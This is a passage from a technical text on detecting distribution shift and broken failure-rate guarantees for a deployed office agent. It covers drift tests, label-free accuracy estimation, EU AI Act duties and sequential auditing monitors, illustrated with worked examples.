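| 6.2% | 34% | 14.4% |
| 14.4% | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| 8.1% | 30.2% | 13.0% |

Every published figure is wrong, but the errors shrink as the figures approach 10.8%. If 10.8% were published, amendments would make up about a quarter of requests and the published rate would be correct. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable.

Repeated correction does not always work. If the share of amendments falls by 3 points instead of 2 for every additional point in the published rate, the actual failure rate ends up alternating between 1.3% and 19%, because the sales team sends many amendments when the company publishes the low figure and none when it publishes the high one.

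Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for convergence. Let a change in the model's parameters move the resulting distribution by at most ε times as much, in Wasserstein distance. Retraining converges to a stable point if

ε < γ / β

where γ is a lower limit on how strongly the loss function curves, and β is an upper limit on how fast its gradient can change. For a published failure rate with a squared-error loss, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. In other words, a change of one point in the published rate must change the actual rate by less than one point. In the office example, ε is 0.77 when the sales team reacts mildly and 1.16 when it reacts strongly.

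A stable failure rate of 10.8% is accurate, but the company might want a much lower one. It could publish a separate rate for each kind of request. The sales team would then see that the agent fails on 40% of amendments, and that figure would stay correct however many they sent, as long as the new amendments were no harder than the old ones. But they may be harder, because people who trust the agent with simple amendments may start giving it difficult ones.

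### Who is responsible in the European Union

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and places it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Many of the provider's duties depend on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Careless wording in sales materials can therefore widen the purpose for which the provider is responsible.

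The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that filter job applications or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only handles refunds, address changes and routine contract amendments would normally fall outside this group. Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system,
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or
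- changes the intended purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

If the company started using the office agent to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would have to cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25 covers changes of purpose and substantial modifications, and many goal shifts are neither. A rise in amendments from 5% to 40% of requests would not change the office agent's purpose. A recruitment agent whose provider tested it mainly on applications from engineers might start to receive applications from nurses. If its stated purpose is to rank job applicants, responsibility stays with the original provider, even though only the deployer may know that the applicants have changed.

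The Act addresses this problem through monitoring. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, under a documented plan. Deployers may supply some of the data. Under Article 26, they must monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Neither article prescribes a statistical test or a limit on how much the mix of requests may change, so a provider could track only an overall failure rate and miss a growing group of goals on which the system fails.

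These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system on the market before its date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, so a change in what people ask of it would not bring it under them.

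## Detecting a change from the requests alone

A company sees a customer's request as soon as it arrives, but it may take weeks to find out whether the office agent handled it correctly, and nobody ever checks most requests. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found that monitoring therefore depends heavily on indirect evidence, such as how far incoming data have moved from the training data. This evidence is quick and easy to collect. It can show that the requests have changed, but not that the agent fails more often.

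### A two-sample test, step by step

A two-sample test is a statistical check of whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. Here, the two sets are the demonstration tasks and a window of recent requests, such as the last 100.

The developer first has to represent each request in a form that a program can compare. The simplest representation is a category, such as "refund". A finer one is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The test can detect a change only if the representation preserves it. If all amendments share one category, for example, the test will miss a rise in those that involve foreign subsidiaries.

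The next step is to measure the distance between the two sets. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel distance. It requires a measure of similarity between two requests (the kernel), which for embeddings usually falls from 1 for identical requests towards 0 for very different ones. Then

squared distance = average similarity of two old requests + average similarity of two new requests − 2 × average similarity of an old and a new request

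For the office agent, let the similarity be 1 for two requests of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Two random requests are of the same kind 55.5% of the time under the old 70/25/5 mix and 36% of the time under the new 40/20/40 mix. A random old request and a random new one match 35% of the time. The squared distance between the mixes is therefore 0.555 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.215.

Even two samples from the same distribution differ a little, so the developer needs an alarm level. A permutation test sets one by pooling the old and new requests, dividing them at random into two groups, and calculating the distance between the groups, then repeating the division and calculation thousands of times. With 100 requests in each group, only about 5% of these random divisions give a squared distance above 0.025. When the sales team's contracts arrive, the squared distance is 0.215, which sets off the alarm.

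Instead of a kernel, the developer can use a separator, the classifier used in domain-adaptation theory to tell old requests from new ones. The developer trains it on half of the data and tests it on the other half. In the office example, the best separator is right 67.5% of the time, or about 135 times in a balanced test of 200 requests. Random guessing would get 113 or more right less than 5% of the time.

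A 5% alarm level is too high for continuous monitoring. If nothing changed, a daily test would still raise about 18 false alarms a year, and limiting these to one a year would require a level of 0.27%. But a stricter level makes real changes take longer to detect. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off between false alarms and detection delay as the basic one in monitoring.

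With small windows, the test misses changes that matter. If amendments rise from 5% to 10% of requests, the office agent's failure rate rises from 3.2% to 5.1%, but the squared distance is only 0.004. With 100 requests in each group, the test would usually not detect this change.

### How much data the tests need

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is an early comparison of these methods. The researchers altered two collections of small images in many ways, such as by adding noise, rotating the images or removing examples of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change at a 5% alarm level. The best method overall compared the probabilities that an existing image classifier assigned to each class, rather than the images themselves. It ran a separate test for each class and corrected for running several tests at once.

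| New images in the sample | Best method | Separator | Best method, when the change affects only 10% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 1% | 11% |
| 100 | 47% | 21% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 51% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 67% | 66% |

These averages include some very faint changes, which explains why even 10,000 images were not always enough. The tests could also be too sensitive to be useful. They found a statistically significant but harmless difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

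Another problem is that privacy rules may prevent the developer from reading live traffic to a language model. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Microsoft runs in an office suite with hundreds of millions of users. Within a protected environment, a language model describes each interaction along 17 dimensions, such as the user's intent, the subject and the tone. Four more, such as the number of words, come directly from the data. Only these descriptions leave the environment.

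For each dimension, the system calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance between live traffic and a test set, then compares it with the average distance after randomly shuffling the test set's shares among the categories. The score is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if the test set is no closer to live traffic than the shuffled versions are on average. The overall score is a weighted average of the dimension scores. Experts give more weight to dimensions they consider important, and the system reduces the weight of those that largely repeat others.

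A hand-assembled test set for Excel file creation scored only 0.284. An automated judge rated the accuracy of the product's work at 4.29 out of 5 on this set, but at 3.71 on artificial requests whose mix matched live traffic. The hand-assembled set had probably made the product look better than it was for actual users. But the comparison relies on artificial requests and an automated judge, so it doesn't establish how often users' real requests failed.

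### Why distance is not harm

Suppose the company moves many of its customers to a new billing system instead of receiving the sales team's contracts. Those customers all have to confirm their addresses, so the mix of requests becomes 35% refunds, 60% address changes and 5% amendments.

| | 40/20/40 | 35/60/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance from the demonstrations | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Squared kernel distance | 0.215 | 0.245 |
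| Accuracy of the best separator | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Failure rate | 16.8% | 3.55% |

Both mixes are equally far from the demonstrations in total variation, and the nearly harmless one is farther in kernel distance. The harmful mix is farther in Jensen–Shannon distance, but only because that measure is very sensitive to a rare category becoming common, and the rare category in this example happens to be the difficult one. None of these measures takes the agent's failure rates into account. A test can even signal a change when the agent is doing better, for instance because the company has stopped giving it amendments.

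Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, found a similar mismatch in real prompts. They used WildChat, a collection of a million user queries to OpenAI's models, and divided the English prompts by date, type of user and location. They fine-tuned one copy of a language model on prompts from one group and another copy on prompts from a second. Both copies answered new prompts from the second group, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They measured similarity with MAUVE, an embedding-based score where 1 means that two sets of texts look the same.

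| What separates the groups | Average similarity of prompts | Comparisons that the copy from the other group lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | Not measured |
| Date | 0.54 | 44% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% |

Prompts from different types of user were the most similar, yet the model from the wrong group lost almost twice as often as when only the date differed. Part of this difference comes from the design, because both copies in the comparisons by date had trained on earlier months and so had much more training data in common. Within those comparisons, similarity fell and losses rose as the time gap grew. The distance between sets of prompts can therefore be a useful warning for one kind of change without measuring harm across all kinds.

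A developer can make the distance more relevant by giving more weight to features of the requests that predict failure. Levit and colleagues looked for such features in 5,293 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Only seven features had a stable link with satisfaction, including the type of intent, the subject and the number of words. Even these improved the predictions only slightly.

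Another approach tests whether a model can change its answers on new cases while still answering old ones correctly. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) develops it for models that classify rows in a table. Its monitor briefly retrains part of the model to correctly answer some old cases whose answers are known, while contradicting the model's earlier answers on a batch of new cases whose answers are not. If the new cases resemble the old ones, the two aims conflict and the error on the old cases stays high. If the new cases are very different, the model can do both, so the monitor raises an alarm when the error on the old cases ends up unusually low.

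On 14 datasets, this monitor matched or outperformed 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts and was much less likely to raise an alarm on harmless ones. The theory behind it is weaker than the experimental results. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the error falls when the shift is severe enough, but their condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they estimated it. They also prove that a 5% alarm level with 99 calibration runs gives at most 6% false alarms when the inputs have not changed. This limit does not apply to harmless shifts like the 35/60/5 mix.

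### Changes that the tests miss

A rare new kind of request has little effect on the distance, however badly the agent handles it. Suppose one request in 200 asks the office agent to transfer an account to another person, and the agent always gets this wrong. A window of 100 requests has a 61% chance of containing no such request, and a single one barely changes the average similarity. When a change affects only a small share of the data, Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for unusual individual requests instead.

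The requests may also stay the same while the right response to them changes. When the company starts to prefer store credit to cash, customers' messages don't change, so measuring the distance between old and new messages won't reveal the new preference. This is the concept shift that Kouw and Loog describe. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) calls it real drift, to distinguish it from virtual drift, which is a change in the inputs. Only virtual drift is visible in unlabelled data. The review of production monitoring found only two sources that monitored real drift.

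In other cases, the standard of success depends on something the message doesn't mention, such as a customer's country. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls this the unobservable part of a shift, because it involves variables that a language model cannot capture from the text. A developer can sometimes make it observable by adding the missing information, such as standing instructions and customer records, to the representation being compared.

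A monitor that checks only requests also misses changes in the agent itself. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) instead applies a two-sample test to a model's outputs, comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the first token of its answer at different times. Across hundreds of commercial language model endpoints, this method detected dozens of changes that the providers had not explained.

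A test can miss slow changes if the developer keeps updating the reference set. Suppose the office agent receives 200 requests a week, and the share that are amendments rises by one percentage point a week, from 5% to 40%, which raises the failure rate from 3.2% to 16.8%. If the developer compares each week's share with the previous week's, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm in only 5% to 7% of weeks, hardly more often than if nothing were changing. A comparison with the original 1,000 test tasks would almost certainly raise an alarm by the tenth week, when amendments reach 15%.

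*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which deals with online retail, uses a moving reference to detect when a stream changes and a fixed one to compare current data with the period before the drift. A competence guarantee requires a fixed reference because it still refers to the original demonstrations. With a fixed reference, however, the alarm keeps sounding after a change that the company has already examined and accepted. The developer can then replace the reference set, but should renew the guarantee for the new mix at the same time.

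### Estimating the failure rate without checking results

Some methods go further and estimate the failure rate itself from unlabelled requests. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose one that uses the model's confidence in its answers. For the office agent, it would work as follows:

1. The agent gives a confidence score for each of the 1,000 test tasks, on which it failed 32 times.
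2. The developer chooses a threshold so that exactly 32 scores fall below it.
3. The estimated failure rate in deployment is the share of new requests whose scores fall below the same threshold.

If 168 of the next 1,000 requests have scores below the threshold, the estimated failure rate is 16.8%. This estimate is correct as long as the number of low-scoring requests matches the number of failures, even if the low-scoring requests aren't the ones that fail.

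Garg and colleagues compared this method with several others. In one experiment, image classifiers sorted pictures of living things into broad groups. The new pictures contained either the same subgroups as the training data or different ones. For example, a classifier trained on some dog breeds might be tested on others. The last two columns give the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

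| Method | Estimated accuracy | Assumption about the new data | Gap, same subgroups | Gap, new subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | The model's average confidence | Average confidence equals accuracy | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| Difference of confidences | Old accuracy plus the change in average confidence | Confidence and accuracy change by the same amount | 10.1 | 25.7 |
| Importance weighting by confidence | Old results, weighted to match the new confidence scores | Answers with equal confidence are right as often as before | 11.1 | 27.0 |
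| Disagreement | How often two separately trained models agree | The models disagree as often as one of them is wrong | 9.9 | 23.5 |
| Thresholded confidence | Share of scores above the threshold | The old threshold still matches the number of errors | 4.2 | 11.4 |

The threshold method did best, but its error nearly tripled on new subgroups, which most resemble new kinds of goal. On new subgroups in a similar dataset of non-living things, its average error was 18.3 points. If an office agent's estimate of its own failure rate were this far off, the estimate could not support a guarantee that the rate is at most 5%.

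According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), methods of this sort take all their evidence from the model they evaluate, so if a shift makes the model wrong but leaves it confident, the estimate is wrong too. The paper therefore adds evidence from a separate, broadly trained model. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses a second model to estimate the first one's errors. But if the second model learned what counts as an error from old results, it will also treat cash refunds as correct after the company switches to store credit.

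Garg and colleagues prove that unless one knows something special about the classifier, one can determine its accuracy on new data only if the old labelled data and the new inputs together determine the right answers for those inputs. No method can therefore work for every kind of shift, so even better methods will need assumptions.

Suppose that half of the refund claims at another company are valid, and that 80% of the valid claims and 20% of the invalid ones mention a damaged product. The company's agent pays every claim, so it is wrong half the time. The share of claims that mention damage then rises from 50% to 65%. This could have happened in two ways.

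- A new web form may have prompted more customers to mention damage. If a claim that mentions damage is still valid 80% of the time, and one that does not is still valid 20% of the time, the agent is now wrong on 41% of claims. This is covariate shift.
- A bad batch of products may have led to more valid claims. If customers with valid and invalid claims still write as they did before, 75% of claims are now valid and the agent is wrong on 25%. This is label shift.

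The old decisions and the new messages are identical in both cases, so the developer has to learn the cause of the change from another source. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimation commonly assumes covariate shift, and that researchers have studied it mainly under strong assumptions about where the change comes from.

### Algorithms that certify a low error or refuse

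Testable learning with distribution shift builds the possibility of refusal into the learning method. In this model, which comes from Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, a learner receives labelled examples from the demonstration distribution and unlabelled ones from the deployment distribution. It either accepts and outputs a classifier, or rejects. In the simplest version, a single rule from a known class gives the right answer for every old and new example. The learner must then satisfy two conditions:

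- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, any classifier that it outputs has a deployment error of at most ε.
- Completeness: if the old and new inputs have the same distribution, it accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

A learner can achieve soundness alone by always rejecting, or completeness alone by always accepting. Completeness does not require accepting inputs that have shifted harmlessly, so a learner may reject the 35/60/5 mix and still satisfy the definition. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a tolerant version, in which the learner must also accept slightly different distributions.

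Such a learner could work by looking for new examples on which the remaining candidate rules differ. In the late-refund example, paying everyone and paying only within 30 days differ on 10% of new refund requests, so a learner with an error limit of, say, 2% would reject. If only 1% of the requests were late, it could accept, since the wrong rule would give the wrong answer on at most 1% of requests.

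Another method compares moments, which are averages of the input features and of their products. The learner rejects if any moment up to a certain degree differs too much between the demonstrations and deployment. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the demonstrations and uses its sign as the classifier. This works for rules that lie between two polynomials whose average squared gap is small in the demonstrations. The squared gap is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments and stays small in deployment if the moments match. The drawback is the number of moments to check, which is about 4.6 million for 100 features up to degree 4.

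These algorithms work without assumptions about the new inputs, but they do restrict the training inputs. The results of Klivans and colleagues cover classes such as decision trees and halfspaces (rules that add up weighted features and output "yes" if the total exceeds a limit). The efficient algorithms require training inputs that follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction or independent coin flips. Office requests follow neither of these distributions.

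Some restriction of this kind is probably unavoidable. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without assumptions about the training distribution, efficient testable learning is no easier than learning in which the learner rejects individual inputs instead of a whole dataset. Researchers already believed this second kind of learning to be intractable, even for halfspaces. If it were tractable, the equivalence would be useful, because an agent that rejects individual inputs could refuse the new deletion requests and continue to handle refunds.

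*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to neural networks that predict numbers. It places milder conditions on the training data, which require that the inputs be bounded and meet a further technical condition, or that extreme values be sufficiently rare. For networks with one hidden layer of a standard type, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of features and the required accuracy. For more general networks, it can grow exponentially with the number of neurons in the first layer, and even faster with depth, so the method is far from practical for a large language model. The algorithm also trains its own network, whereas a company usually wants to certify an agent it already has.

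When no rule in the class is right for every old and new example, the certificate contains the joint error λ. In the version for neural networks, the certified error is

opt + λ + ε

where opt is the lowest error that any network in the class achieves on the training distribution. For classifiers, Klivans and colleagues certify an error of at most a constant times λ, plus ε, and prove that no algorithm can avoid a term proportional to λ. If the learner in the late-refund example considers only rules that ignore the date, it accepts and pays everyone. The certificate is valid at both the strict and the generous company, but neither can calculate the error that it allows.

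*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the opt term for classifiers. If the best classifier in the class is wrong on 3.2% of requests and nothing has shifted, the certified error falls from 9.6% to 6.4%, plus ε in both cases. The method chooses a classifier by comparing its answers on the new requests with those of every rule in the class. The more accurate a rule was in the demonstrations, the less the chosen classifier is allowed to differ from it on the new requests. This comparison needs no new labels, but λ stays in the certified error.

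## Detecting a broken guarantee from outcomes

A company can also compare the office agent's failures directly with its guarantee. This requires audited outcomes, which are finished tasks that somebody has reliably checked for success or failure. Audits are slower and more expensive than a two-sample test on incoming requests, but they measure the failures that the guarantee limits. They can therefore reveal a rise in failures even when customers' messages look the same as before, and a change in the messages alone doesn't raise an alarm.

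### Violations of the guarantee as evidence

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) developed this approach for robots in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*. They train a policy together with an upper bound on its average cost. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1, which can be just 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. They then run the policy in new environments and calculate whether its average cost there is too far above the bound to be due to chance.

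The ceiling comes from PAC-Bayes theory. An agent usually does better on the tasks it trained on than on new ones, which is why the office agent's developer kept 1,000 tasks out of training. A PAC-Bayes bound allows the developer to use the training tasks anyway, but adds a margin that depends on how much the training changed the policy. The developer first chooses a probability distribution over policies, P₀, without looking at the training environments. Training turns it into another distribution, P. With m training environments and confidence 1 − δ, a policy drawn at random from P satisfies

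average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √( (D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)) / 2m )

where D₂ is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far P has moved from P₀. With 10,000 environments and 99% confidence, the margin is at least 3.3 percentage points. Traditional PAC-Bayes bounds limit only the average cost over all the policies in P, so checking one would mean running many policies in every new environment. The version above holds for the single policy that the robot actually uses.

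Farid and colleagues propose two detectors. The first calculates a p-value. If the true cost is still at or below the ceiling, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of the average cost in n new environments exceeding the ceiling by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). The detector raises an alarm when this bound falls below a chosen level, such as 5%. For example, if the ceiling is 10% and a robot fails at three of four grasps, t is 0.65 and the bound is 3.4%, so the detector raises an alarm.

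The second detector uses a confidence interval. It subtracts √(ln(1/δ′)/2n) from the observed cost and raises an alarm if the result is still above the ceiling. This is the same inequality rearranged, but it also accounts for the chance that the ceiling was wrong from the start. If that chance is at most δ, the total probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′.

Both detectors can also give an all-clear, declaring that the policy is doing no worse than in training, if its cost is far enough below a lower limit on the training cost. In all other cases they return "unknown". The confidence-interval detector also has a limit on misses, but it counts only false all-clears, so a detector that always returned "unknown" would satisfy it. The office agent could never get an all-clear, because its observed failure rate of 3.2% is smaller than the 3.9-point margin. The lower limit is therefore zero,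 and no failure rate can be below zero.

The table shows the results of the grasping and drone experiments. The arm had learned to pick up mugs using 500 training examples, with a 10% ceiling on its failure rate. The drone's penalty depended on how close it came to an obstacle.

| Change | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bowls instead of mugs, simulated arm | 4 | Alarm |
| Bowls instead of mugs, real arm | 3 | Alarm |
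| Mugs spread over a wider area, real arm | 10 for each of five ranges | Alarm only at the widest range, 0.5 metres |
| Fewer obstacles, real drone | 10 | No alarm |
| Narrower gaps between obstacles, real drone | 10 | Undecided |
| Wind from a fan, real drone | 10 for each wind setting | Alarm at full strength, about 5 metres per second |

The drone steered by depth images, which do not show wind. A detector that relied on those images or on the policy's output could not have detected the change in wind.

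Farid and colleagues also simulated a harmless change, in which the number and arrangement of obstacles differed from training but the drone's average performance was almost the same. They compared their outcome-based detectors with two standard detectors that use the policy network's confidence in its choices. On test sets of 10 environments each, the standard detectors raised an alarm 100% and 98.6% of the time, while the outcome-based detectors did so 0.1% of the time.

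The arm needed so few trials because it did so much worse with bowls than with mugs. For the office agent, with a ceiling of 7.1% and a new failure rate of 16.8%, the same formula requires about 160 audited outcomes. The formula assumes the developer fixes the batch size in advance. Farid and colleagues leave environments that arrive one at a time to future work, but an office agent's outcomes arrive that way, and a company will want to look at them as they come in.

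### Checking after every task

Repeating an ordinary test after every outcome leads to many false alarms, as it does with tests on requests. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this for a common industry practice, running a test at the 5% level on a moving window of results each time a new result arrives. On two datasets, this practice raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of streams in which nothing had changed.

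A sequential test avoids this problem. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines such a test as one whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, no matter how often someone checks the results or when they stop.

One can construct a sequential test as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with €1 and bets all of it against the guarantee on every audited outcome. Let p₀ be the failure rate under the guarantee and r the higher rate that the gambler suspects. After each outcome, the gambler's capital changes by a factor of

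- r / p₀ if the agent failed
- (1 − r) / (1 − p₀) if it succeeded

With p₀ at 3.2% and r at 16.8%, each failure multiplies the capital by 5.25 and each success by 0.86. The capital is therefore a likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the outcomes so far are at a failure rate of 16.8% than at 3.2%.

If the agent fails 3.2% of the time, the average factor is 0.032 × 5.25 + 0.968 × 0.86 = 1, so the bets are fair. No stopping rule can make fair bets profitable on average. If many gamblers play this game and each stops on reaching €20, their average capital is still at most €1, so at most one in 20 can ever reach €20. This is Ville's inequality. If the alarm is set at €20, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however many audits are run. If the agent fails less than 3.2% of the time, the bets lose money on average and a false alarm is even less likely.

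The capital grows quickly when failures are frequent. Two failures in the first four audits trigger an alarm, as do three in the first 16.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that this limit holds even when outcomes aren't independent, provided that the chance of failure on each task, given all earlier outcomes, never exceeds p₀. Auditing many near-identical requests from one customer would break this condition, so the company should spread its audits over many customers.

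### How long detection takes

The detection delay is the number of tasks or audits between a harmful change and the alarm. To estimate it, one compares the logarithm of the capital needed for an alarm with the average growth of that logarithm per audit. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the formula

expected number of audits ≈ ln(1/α) / [ r ln(r/p₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p₀)) ]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easy it is to tell the two failure rates apart. For a false-alarm level of 5%, the numerator is about 3. The figures in the table apply if the company audits one task in 50, chosen at random.

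| Failure rate rises from 3.2% to | Growth per audit | Audits before the alarm | Tasks before the alarm | Additional failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8% | 0.153 | About 20 | About 1,000 | About 136 |
| 5% | 0.0045 | About 670 | About 33,000 | About 600 |

The smaller rise causes more than four times as many additional failures before the alarm, because it takes much longer to detect. If the agent receives 200 requests a week, the company audits four of them and would detect the larger rise after about five weeks and the smaller one after more than three years.

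These figures assume that the gambler bets on exactly the right new failure rate. A gambler who expects 16.8% when the real rate is 5% loses about 6% of the capital per audit on average and will probably never reach €20. The opposite mistake is less serious, because a gambler who expects 5% when the real rate is 16.8% needs about 50 audits instead of 20. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* avoids relying on a single guess by dividing the initial capital equally among many possible rates. If there are ten rates and one is correct, the money on that rate has to grow 200-fold to raise the alarm by itself, which takes about 35 audits.

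The figures also apply only if the change is already present when monitoring begins. If the agent first works as promised for 100 audits, the gambler expecting 16.8% will typically have about a hundredth of a cent left, and will then need about 80 more audits to detect the change. A common remedy is the CUSUM method, which resets the capital to €1 whenever it falls below that. With unlimited resets, a false alarm will come eventually, so the company sets the average time between false alarms rather than the chance of ever having one. With an alarm at €1,000, false alarms are at least 1,000 audits apart on average, and a rise to 16.8% is detected after about 45 audits.

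The original failure rate of 3.2% is only an estimate, so a test of the guarantee itself has to set p₀ to the ceiling of 7.1%. Detecting a rate of 16.8% then takes about 57 audits. The total probability of a false alarm is up to 10%, because the ceiling has a 5% chance of being too low. A rise to 5% does not violate this guarantee, so a company that wants to detect such a rise needs a lower ceiling, which requires a larger test before deployment.

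### Choosing which tasks to audit

Most audits of the office agent are of refunds it handled correctly, so random auditing is an inefficient way to find problems with other kinds of request. Suppose a new contract template raises the failure rate on amendments from 40% to 80% while the mix of requests stays the same. The overall failure rate rises only from 3.2% to 5.2%, which takes about 550 random audits to detect. If the company instead tests each of the three kinds of request separately, giving each test a third of the 5% false-alarm level, it can detect the change with about 12 audited amendments. Random auditing would take about 245 audits to include that many, but the company can also select amendments directly.

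Li found the same advantage in an experiment with a language model's answers. When quality fell on only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop at any of three sampling rates, but one that tested each topic separately did.

Separate failure rates do not show whether amendments have become more common, but the company can find out by counting requests, without any audits.

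### Adding a model's judgements to human audits

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many from a model. In their experiments, a human labels one item at each time step. A judge model labels the same item and 15 others. In the simplest version, the estimated failure rate is

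judge's failure rate on the other items + average of (human's verdict − judge's verdict) on the items that both labelled

where a verdict is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Suppose the office agent fails on 16.8% of requests, but the judge notices only half of the failures. The judge's rate is 8.4% and the human audits add the missing 8.4 points. The estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, as long as the human verdicts are right and both sets of items come from the same stream of requests.

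The monitor calculates a lower limit on the average failure rate since deployment and raises an alarm when this limit exceeds an upper limit on the original rate plus a tolerance. The lower limit is valid at every step, as in a sequential test. But an average over the whole period responds slowly to a late change. If the office agent fails on 3.2% of its first 1,000 requests and 16.8% afterwards, its average takes about 400 more requests to exceed 7.1%.

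Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered benchmark questions. They introduced harder questions from step 200, and the average failure rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the human labels. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and an adjustable weight on its labels, the alarm came at around step 450, so the delay after step 280 was about a third shorter than with human labels alone.

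The improvement is modest partly because using the judge widens the range of values a single estimate can take, and the statistical limit has to allow for the wider range. With the judge at full weight, the range grows from [0, 1] to [−1, 2].

The main experiments allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, so a company that wanted 5% would have to wait longer. In separate runs without a harmful change, the false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target at every step.

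If the judge becomes less accurate on new goals, detection slows, but the limit on false alarms still holds because humans continue to label a sample of the new requests. Zhang and colleagues adjust the weight on the judge's labels according to how well those labels have recently matched human labels. In their image experiments with an inaccurate judge, adjusting the weight worked about as well as using human labels alone, while a fixed weight could do worse. The adjustment uses the previous 60 steps, so if a judge suddenly becomes unreliable, its labels get too much weight for a while.

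The judge can also change because its provider updates it. Li detects this with a set of 200 old items that humans have labelled. The current judge repeatedly rescores them, and since neither the items nor their labels change, a systematic change in the scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second. It missed the change in the other 10 runs but never identified the system under test as the cause.

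The fixed items cannot show whether an unchanged judge is accurate on new kinds of request. Its scores on old refunds may stay the same even if it assesses deletion requests poorly. The company therefore needs fresh human labels as well as the fixed set.

### Monitoring an agent during a task

Audits take place after a task has ended, often too late to prevent harm. Other monitors follow the agent's steps and could interrupt a run before it fails. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one such monitor, E-valuator, which applies the betting method within a single run. After each step, a verifier model scores the work so far. The capital is the probability of these scores in failed runs divided by their probability in successful runs. If both probabilities were known exactly, an alarm that stops a run when the capital reaches 1/α would interrupt at most a fraction α of successful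 runs.

A developer has to estimate these probabilities from earlier runs, which may not resemble runs with new goals. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor with the same limitation. The monitor predicts drone crashes, and the limits on its false alarms and missed failures hold for new environments only if these come from the same distribution as the training environments. A change of goals can therefore invalidate the guarantee for such a monitor along with the guarantee for the agent.

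*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested monitors that need little enough computation to run at every step. The monitors use a numerical summary of the agent's output, the probabilities of its words, and data about its actions, such as which tools it called and how long they took. The main monitor learns from successful runs to predict the next step, then adds up its prediction errors over a run with the CUSUM method. The alarm threshold is set so that about 5% of successful validation runs exceed it. The full collection contains 2,823 runs, mostly with small open models and some with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

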